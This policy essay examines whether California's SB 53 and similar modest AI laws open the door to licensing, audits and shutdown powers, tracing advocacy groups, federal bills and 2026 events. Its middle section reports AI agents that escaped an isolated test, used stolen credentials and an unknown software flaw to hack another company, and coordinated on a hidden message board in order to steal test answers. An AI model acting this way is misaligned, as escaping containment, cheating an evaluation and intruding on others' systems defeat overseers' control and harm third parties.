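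People who want strict rules also worry that a weak requirement can take the place of a strong one. If a state already requires audits from some future date, legislators may decide that the subject needs no more attention. Nobody has shown that this has happened with AI, but it is as plausible as a weak audit rule leading to a stronger one, and the two effects could partly cancel out.

PauseAI, a campaign group, seeks an international pause on training the most powerful general systems. ControlAI, a group that began in Britain, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Neither group sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, set out a fuller legislative programme in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024). The paper called for licences for the most advanced general-purpose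 systems, with developers required to prove their systems safe. Auditors working for the government or accredited by it could have forbidden a release. A system's training compute, size, amount of training data or score on a test could each have been enough to require a licence.

The institute argued that delay would make regulation harder, because rules that arrive after a technology has spread through society are more disruptive, as social media had shown. It didn't suggest starting with disclosure, but it did propose setting up the regulator in stages. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency began as a directorate of the Department of Homeland Security and later gained more independence. The institute thought the Department of Commerce or the Department of Energy could "incubate" an AI agency in the same way. That same month, June 2024, Dean Ball was warning that a new AI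 office would grow. The institute's agency would have become more independent over time, but it would have had wide powers from the start.

Critics have been too quick to attribute one group's aims to another. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) put the Center for AI Safety, ARI, PauseAI and others into one coalition and wrote that most of it saw a forcible halt to research as desirable but impractical. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said something similar about his own group. In its published plan, by contrast, ARI assumes that frontier development will continue under supervision, and Landau-Taylor offered no evidence that its staff privately want development to stop. He also expected that if these groups convinced Washington that AI was too important to leave to private companies, the government would drive AI research for military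 purposes rather than regulate it to a halt.

### The roadmaps side by side

| Group | Stated end point | Disclosure or testing as a step towards it? | Record on the state bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Testing and safeguards written into law | No; asked for the stricter bill first | Sponsored SB 1047 |
| Encode AI | "Trust-but-verify" oversight | Only by implication, since SB 53 lost its audits | Sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 |
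| Secure AI Project | SB 53's disclosure rules | No stage beyond them in the bill it sponsored | Sponsored SB 53 |
| Economic Security California Action | Public computing, transparency and safety standards | No; called SB 53 the conclusion of a campaign | Sponsored SB 53; its parent group sponsored SB 1047 |
| ARI | Binding federal standards, government examiners, emergency halts | Yes; state laws were "necessary steps" | Called SB 53 a good first step; preferred the June text of RAISE |
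| Anthropic | Independent evaluation and power to block dangerous releases | Yes, in its own documents from 2024 to 2026 | Gave SB 1047 measured support; backed SB 53 and RAISE |
| Future of Life Institute | Licences and a central federal regulator | No; wanted licences at once | Sponsored none |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Worldwide shutdown of frontier development | No; expected compromises to be ineffective | Sponsored none; not a registered supporter of SB 1047 by June 2024 |
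| PauseAI and ControlAI | International pause; ban on superintelligence | Seek the pause or ban directly | Sponsored none |

ARI and Anthropic describe disclosure as a step toward supervised development, in which the government could stop particular models. The groups with the strictest goals do not describe disclosure as a step.

### Next steps written into federal testing bills

Members of Congress have also proposed later stages in bills. On 19 December 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Hassan's office said in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that a new office in the Department of Commerce would work with industry to defend models against misuse by foreign adversaries.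 The government technology news site FedScoop described the bill's evaluation as a "take-home test" for developers.

The description fits how developers would have taken the test. The office would have designed an evaluation of whether a model made chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats easier to carry out, and developers would have run it themselves and sent in the results. But the office would have graded the results using a standard rubric, and could have taken up to 90 days to review a model. If it found that a developer had not done enough to reduce the risks, it could have prohibited the release. The developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

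Under the bill, developers would not have needed to apply for a licence, and the office could have allowed a model's release by taking no action. The bill did not explicitly require developers to wait for a review to finish, though it let the secretary set timelines by regulation. But it combined a standard that models had to meet with a power to forbid release, and it added a criminal penalty. Opponents of state bills had warned of this sort of regime, and a Republican-led group of senators proposed it before any state had enacted a frontier disclosure law.

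Supporters of stricter rules welcomed the bill. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* praised it as the first federal bill to provide "robust oversight of frontier AI systems". In ARI's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, the group's president, Brad Carson, called it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress". The bill expired with the old Congress two weeks later. Carson's statement shows that ARI publicly backed a government veto over releases nine months before California enacted SB 53, so the state law cannot have given ARI the idea.

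Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill has no step for approving models, although trade press coverage described it as giving that job to the Department of Energy. A developer would have to take part in a testing programme and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Releasing a model without doing so would cost at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperated could release its model whatever the test results.

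| | Romney-led bill, 2024 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models, or ones designed for certain dangerous fields, above 10^26 operations | All AI systems above 10^26 operations |
| Condition on release | Run the government's evaluation, send in the results and give notice | Take part in testing and supply requested material |
| Can officials forbid release because of the results? | Yes | No |
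| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day |
| Who can change the coverage | Congress, on the commerce secretary's advice | The energy secretary proposes and Congress must approve |
| Later stages in the text | Studies of new AI risks every two years | Plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days, with yearly updates |
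| Expiry | None | Seven years, unless Congress renews it |

The bill that requires less of developers has the more ambitious plan for what follows. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent framework to Congress, including "licensing requirements" and ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The testing programme would also prepare options for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely, "including potential nationalization". The recommendations would have to draw on the programme's test results, and a secretary could presumably propose very light licensing. But Congress would be requiring a recommendation on licensing before it had the test results.

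*Review* (2025), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post on the bill, called the testing duty a de facto regulatory scheme that was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort". The prediction is reasonable but too confident. Congress would have to pass the permanent framework, the bill provides no new money, and the programme would end after seven years by default. But its sponsors had called for licensing in 2023 and were now proposing a smaller measure that ordered officials to draft the larger one. The foot-in-the-door argument works better against this bill than against any other from the period, because the same text and the same sponsors support both the intention claim and the text claim. Its testing provisions have not become law, but they have spread to a later draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office, which has sections with matching titles on the duty to participate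 and the evaluation programme.

### Whose plan counts against which bill

An opponent of SB 53 or RAISE could fairly cite Anthropic as an example. The company lobbied for both laws, had already written that disclosure would not be enough, and later asked for a power to block releases. A legislator who voted for SB 53 because a leading developer was comfortable with it should have known that the same developer expected more regulation to follow. ARI is also a fair example, though it had less to do with the state laws.

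The two organizations also worked together more closely than is apparent from their separate publications. Amodei thanked Carson for comments on his essay, and their 2026 preemption proposals share several nearly identical sentences. One may have copied the other, or both may have used an earlier text. Either way, an opponent could reasonably describe their positions on preemption as coordinated. But their plans for stopping a release differ. ARI wants officials to be able to issue emergency orders first and go to court afterwards, while Anthropic left lawmakers to choose between that approach and requiring officials to sue first.

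Quoting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the Future of Life Institute against SB 53 is a much weaker argument. Neither group wrote any of the published case for the bill, and their goals aren't evidence of what Wiener, Encode or Economic Security California Action wanted. The same is true of using the Center for AI Policy's licensing drafts against SB 1047. The drafts help show that a lobby for licensing exists, which is relevant if the worry is about who will exploit a new law, but they don't show that the bill's sponsors belong to it.

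ARI's plan is also a poor argument against a federal disclosure law that would preempt the states. ARI opposed such a law because it thought the law would block stronger rules, so an opponent who cites ARI's aims has to explain why ARI was wrong.

A coalition that passed a disclosure law can pass a licensing law only if enough of its moderate members will go further, and some, such as Ball, have said that they would rather not. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (July 2025) wrote that some meaningful transparency requirement was "prudent and warranted". They proposed that laws should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, not to particular models. They noted that the same legal structure could support anything from disclosure to the oversight that nuclear plants face, with operating licences and constant inspection, and took no position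 on how far to go.

SB 53 works partly in this way, since its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A later legislature could keep that definition and require those companies to hold a licence. That would save some drafting, but legislators who had supported only disclosure would still have to vote for the licence.

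## 2026: stricter proposals and federal controls

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and by the end of the year Governor Newsom was asking for authority to shut down AI models. That year, two members of Congress also proposed a ban on superintelligence backed by prison terms, and federal officials made Anthropic take two models off the market. Opponents of the modest bills had warned of controls like these. But only California had a frontier disclosure law in force when its officials asked for more power, so any causal link between modest laws and stricter controls should be easiest to find there.

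### An attack that SB 53 did not cover

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026 despite an executive order that President Trump had signed to discourage state AI regulation. In February, Scott Wiener said SB 53 would be a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, had escaped from an isolated test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined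 the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later disclosed other cases of agents acting without authorization.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, though a law on incident reporting might be expected to cover such an event. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, to cover such things as injury, death and dangerously deceptive behaviour outside an evaluation. This attack injured nobody and began inside a test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

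The public learned the details because OpenAI published them and let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, investigate. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular in May. They also agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards had worked.

The Reason Foundation had warned that legislators might turn to heavier tools if the state learned nothing from SB 53's reports, and that is roughly what happened. When Mission Local asked about the veto of SB 1047, Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Opponents can fairly quote this to support the text claim. The statement is consistent with the statute's yearly recommendations to the legislature, though it came from an office defending an old veto after an embarrassing summer.

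Wiener, Alex Bores and Nathan Calvin told Mission Local that the veto had been a mistake. Wiener believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and Calvin thought it would have given the state a start on mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. These are guesses by people who supported stricter rules, and a yearly audit might have missed a flaw in one test environment. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto the bill, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna wanted a federal institute to regulate the training methods he blamed for the incident.

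### California returns to audits and shutdowns

The first new laws dealt with auditors. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models for safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a developer goes beyond minimum compliance. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may perform audits needed to comply with state law.

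Neither law requires frontier developers to hire auditors, but they create a recognized profession that would benefit from such a requirement. Volokh thought this was one way a small measure could lead to a larger one. The Business Software Alliance objected to a California-specific auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan introduced them in early 2025, months before SB 53 became law, so its enactment cannot have prompted them.

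Nine days later Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave officials until 16 November to advise on changes to the state's AI safety laws. They had to consider four in particular:

- placing verification organizations inside the labs of large frontier developers
- independent checks on the safety frameworks and reports that companies already file
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular tests that it works
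- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include losses of control like the summer's

Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the governor was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom had also suggested a special session of the legislature.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set the baseline safety standards, which SB 53 leaves to each company. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters gave more details in a story that Lost Coast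 Outpost republished as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier California bills | November 2026 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Required by SB 1047; cut from SB 53 | Mandatory, perhaps with the state assigning the auditors |
| Shutdown | SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut models down; SB 53 did not | Developers must show that they can; the state may order it if they refuse to act |
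| Whistleblowers | Contractors cut from SB 53 | Contractors and former employees protected |
| Reports of critical incidents | Within 15 days under SB 53 | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
| Safety standards | Each company writes its own framework under SB 53 | The state sets a minimum |
| AI that designs AI | Not addressed | Companies disclose the computing power they use for it; the state may cap it |

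Most of these provisions had appeared in California's SB 1047, which failed. The provision in the last row is new, and so is the power to order a shutdown without first going to court. SB 1047 would have left that decision to a judge. None of the published summaries lists a permit for developers. The only licences would be for auditors, who could lose them for lacking independence or technical skill. METR staff member Rif Saurous told a Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

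A bill followed within three weeks. On 7 December, the day legislators returned to Sacramento, AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the bill would put outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt training in an emergency. Whether it becomes law will depend partly on Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

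These proposals would give officials shutdown powers without first requiring developers to get licenses. Developers would normally still decide when to release a model, but officials could overrule them in an emergency. Opponents of SB 53 who warned of shutdown powers were right that California would soon consider them. It did so within 15 months of the law's signing, but the legislature has not yet voted on them.

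### What SB 53 contributed

SB 53, enacted in 2025, made the second round easier to write. In his order, Newsom asked about "amendments to existing state laws" and used the statute's terms, such as "large frontier developers" and "critical safety incidents". Officials did not have to settle again which companies to cover or where reports should go. This fits Volokh's mechanism, in which one step makes the next easier, but it saved little work. Wiener's coalition had already drafted audit and shutdown rules for SB 1047, and opposition in Sacramento and a veto had stopped them.

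The argument also predicts that an early law will win over people who had resisted stricter control, and Newsom is the obvious candidate. His order says that SB 53 and other laws had proved innovation "fully compatible with appropriate guardrails". But SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months and had just missed its first major incident, so it is hard to see what experience could have persuaded him. The order gives other reasons, citing agents that defeated security protocols and hacked other companies, apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons, and calls for regulation from within the industry. Kuang also attributed Newsom's change to growing public alarm.

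OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and raised the CEQA comparison in 2025, also came to want SB 53 strengthened. Its own agents had carried out the attack, which gave it a good reason, unrelated to the experience of complying, to change its position. It still wanted Congress to set national rules.

Wiener had warned in 2025 of a strong reaction if California passed nothing before something went badly wrong. Something did go wrong, and a strong reaction came even though SB 53 was in force. In California the reaction was a set of amendments drafted with four outside experts, while in Congress, which had passed no frontier law, it included a bill to ban superintelligence. This is weak evidence that an existing law gives politicians a milder way to respond, since Newsom and Bernie Sanders would probably have responded differently from each other under any law.

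An opponent could answer that without SB 53 the state would have started from nothing, and that its first law after the attack would have been weaker than these amendments. This is possible, but SB 1047's text and its author were both available. California in 2026 is also only one case for estimating the effect of a modest law after an accident, and no one can observe what the state would have done without the law.

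### Enforcement, and the other states

The most important legal action of the year, Attorney General Rob Bonta's 16 November suit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, did not depend on SB 53 either. According to Boone, Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its conduct is a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

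Both accounts describe the case as one of nuisance, deception and obstruction, and neither mentions a violation of SB 53. If Bonta wins, a court could order far-reaching changes at a frontier developer under doctrines much older than the AI laws. That would resemble how courts expanded CEQA, except that it would not start from a transparency bill.

A weaker link is possible, because Bonta's deception claim rests on OpenAI's safety promises. Requiring a company to publish more gives prosecutors more statements to compare with its conduct. But OpenAI was publishing safety documents before any state required them, so SB 53 can't account for all of its promises.

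New York provides less evidence because its law does not take effect until January 2027. The only change there in 2026 was the March amendment. The office it created can't have expanded its role before opening, so Dean Ball's prediction about a regulator looking for work remains untested. Illinois enacted a frontier law, SB 315, in 2026. The spread of similar laws is a kind of growth, but not the move toward licensing that opponents predicted.

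Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general, Dave Sunday, also responded to the attack by joining a coalition demanding answers from OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition argued that the breach showed OpenAI had failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

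Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It goes beyond anything in the RAAIA and, unlike that draft, has sponsors in Congress.

Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. The first definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The scope of the ban depends largely on how broad a "broad range" has to be, because today's models already match people on many tasks.

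The bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. These systems would then need federal approval before deployment, so the bill combines a prohibition with a licensing regime. The maximum prison sentence would be 20 years in some cases, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

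#### Precursors

The most far-reaching provision would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor" characteristic. Del Schlangen wrote in Reason in November that the bill defines these as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

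Schlangen's main objection is that the ban would cover current models. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the ban would apply to the leading labs' existing products as soon as it took effect. This is a strong reading of the text, and it relies on the sponsors' own claims. The word "possess" might extend the ban to anyone with a copy of a capable open model.

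Schlangen also noted that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations, whereas the RAAIA's felonies required proof of knowledge or intent. Congress thus had a bill that was harsher in some respects than the RAAIA, which Neil Chilson had called authoritarian in the same magazine two years earlier.

#### Where the bill came from

The evidence does not connect the bill to state laws such as California's disclosure law. Sanders's announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but his interest in slowing AI predated the attack. Earlier in 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* cited the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, along with remarks sympathetic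 to slowing down by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei.

The bill also drew support that opponents of the state bills had not expected. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, according to the Associated Press. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

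The main sponsors of the California and New York laws were more cautious. On the day Sanders announced the bill, Wiener and Bores joined other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow down. But Wiener did not call for a full pause, telling Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download and modify countless open models, many of them developed abroad. This is the clearest available test of the intention claim against Wiener. He did not ask for a halt even though he could have endorsed a proposed ban, public alarm would have helped him justify it, and he was running for Congress. But he was also receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, some of whom might have disliked a ban.

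#### The "skinny bill"

The Associated Press considered the full bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. By November, Casar was discussing a smaller bill. He posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, a day after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans.

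Here the strictest demand came first and a narrower one followed. That looks more like bargaining than a foot in the door, but it can be both. A legislator deciding whether to support the skinny bill would know that its main champion also wants a ban on superintelligence, so Volokh's presumption against the smaller measure would apply.

The skinny bill also probably would not be modest. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the full bill, which Schlangen says uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. If the skinny bill instead used the first precursor characteristic as its definition, it would prohibit any system that can automate AI research, and the sponsors say such systems already exist. A workable ban would need to distinguish models that help researchers from models that replace them.

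Newsom's recommendations for a cap on recursive self-improvement appeared a week after Casar's interview. California had a frontier law and Congress did not, yet both were considering the same restriction. A common cause is therefore a likelier explanation than California's existing law, and METR's findings on how fast AI was speeding up its own development are a good candidate.

### Federal release control without an AI statute

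The federal government was the only government that controlled a release in 2026. It did so in June, before the Hugging Face attack became public, under an administration that had discouraged states from regulating AI at all.

Early that month, Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. It called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government early access to frontier models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article on the legal analysis site Lawfare, later put the access period at up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Just Security, another legal site, explained that the president could not have imposed a licensing regime without authority from Congress, and predicted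 that the courts would quickly block any attempt.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. These controls, which let the government restrict who receives sensitive technology, predate every frontier AI bill. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic presumably had to withdraw the models for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. It put them back on the market on 1 July.

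At first it was unclear whether the government had singled out Anthropic. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of trusted entities vetted by the government. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this to settle the question, writing that OpenAI's model was waiting for government approval. In early August the administration reportedly finalized the voluntary framework but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which called it voluntary "in name only".

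#### A foot in the federal door

Some opponents had predicted this. Before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made the foot-in-the-door argument against federal vetting of models, warning that a registration process could turn into a licensing regime. Once a company needed approval to earn revenue, it argued, an administration could extract concessions from it. The institute also warned that Washington's "justifiable initial intentions" could lead to control over AI products like Beijing's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on 26 June, says its writer had described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime when Trump signed it, and concludes that events proved this correct.

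These predictions came true faster than any others in this debate. The same administration introduced a voluntary programme and, days later, compulsory control. But the order gave the Commerce Department no new power over releases, and the department could have issued the same export restriction if Trump had never signed the order. The order may have made officials pay closer attention to new models, or the same security fears may have led to both the order and the restriction.

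Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* offered a different motive. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over limits on the military use of Claude, and the article suggested that officials were punishing the company more than they feared the model. OpenAI's treatment two weeks later suggests this wasn't the whole explanation, though it doesn't rule out a grudge against Anthropic. The article called the result the worst version of licensing, an arbitrary system imposed after the fact. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way.

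Licensing opponents might find the comparison with the RAAIA uncomfortable, because that draft at least gave developers published criteria, a deadline and an appeal, and the June restrictions offered no such process. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reported that case-by-case interventions without clear rules had created major uncertainty for the industry. Jason Green-Lowe correctly predicted that the government would intervene in an AI emergency whatever the law was. Whether it also overreacted, as he feared, depends on how dangerous the withdrawn models were, which the administration has not made easy to judge.

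These events are also a problem for the argument against state laws. The Commerce Department would have had the same power to stop a release under export controls even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53 and Hochul had vetoed RAISE.

### Competing explanations

By September, a Democratic governor, a Republican administration and a socialist senator were all making stricter demands. Four explanations are plausible, and the order of events helps distinguish between them.

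Incidents best explain what happened from late July onward. Newsom's order, Sanders's announcement, Bonta's lawsuit and the Pennsylvania coalition all cite them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary company reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting with powers to investigate. But the Hugging Face attack can't explain the June order or the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, because it was not yet public.

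Growing capabilities fit the June events better as an explanation. The administration acted on cybersecurity fears about new models, and Amodei had called for binding rules that month because of what Mythos could do. The capability explanation also fits the autumn proposals on recursive self-improvement, a subject the state laws barely addressed. It overlaps with the first explanation because more capable agents can cause more serious incidents.

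Public opinion is harder to measure. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown, and potential presidential candidates rushed to publish AI plans. Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. But local votes on data centres may reflect concerns about land, water and electricity bills, so they do not necessarily show support for a licensing regime.

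The election results for the industry's political groups are similarly ambiguous. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate races. Two of them, both linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

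Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But it had spent about $15 million on Bores, who lost his New York primary, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Most Republicans whom either side supported in the closest races also lost. The results reflect a bad night for Republicans more than they reflect AI policy. They could still matter through Volokh's momentum mechanism if legislators conclude that they have less to fear from the industry's money.

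The case that earlier state laws led to stricter measures is weakest for the federal ones. Officials in Washington used older powers, and Sanders drew on a campaign for a pause that dates from 2023. The case is stronger in California, where SB 53 gave legislators definitions, an office to receive reports and a visible gap to close. Even there, the demand for audits and shutdown capability came from Wiener's 2024 bill, and an attack by AI agents revived that demand.

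### Predictions and outcomes by December 2026

| Predicted step | Did it happen? | By whom | Link to an earlier modest law |
|---|---|---|---|
| More disclosure and faster incident reports | Proposed in California | Newsom's officials and expert advisers | Strong: would amend SB 53 |
| Mandatory outside audits | Proposed; California has laws on auditors but no duty for developers to hire them | Newsom's officials; sponsors of the Assure Act | Partial: would verify SB 53 filings, but SB 1047 had required audits first |
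| A new regulator that expands its role | Not yet | New York's office opens in 2027 | Untested |
| Heavy litigation like that under CEQA | One major suit so far | California's attorney general | None reported: the suit relies on nuisance and deception claims |
| State licensing of developers | No | Nobody in the states with frontier laws | None |
| State shutdown powers | Proposed | Newsom's officials; sponsors of the Assure Act; supported by Becerra | Partial: SB 53's gap helped the case, but the incidents prompted it |
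| Federal control over releases | Yes, in June | Trump administration | None to state laws; a voluntary federal order came days earlier |
| Federal licensing by statute | Proposed | Sanders and Casar | None found |
| Ban on superintelligence | Proposed | Sanders and Casar | None found; the sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack |
| Prison terms for developers | Proposed, up to 20 years | Sanders and Casar | None found; a Republican-led Senate bill had proposed ten years in 2024 |
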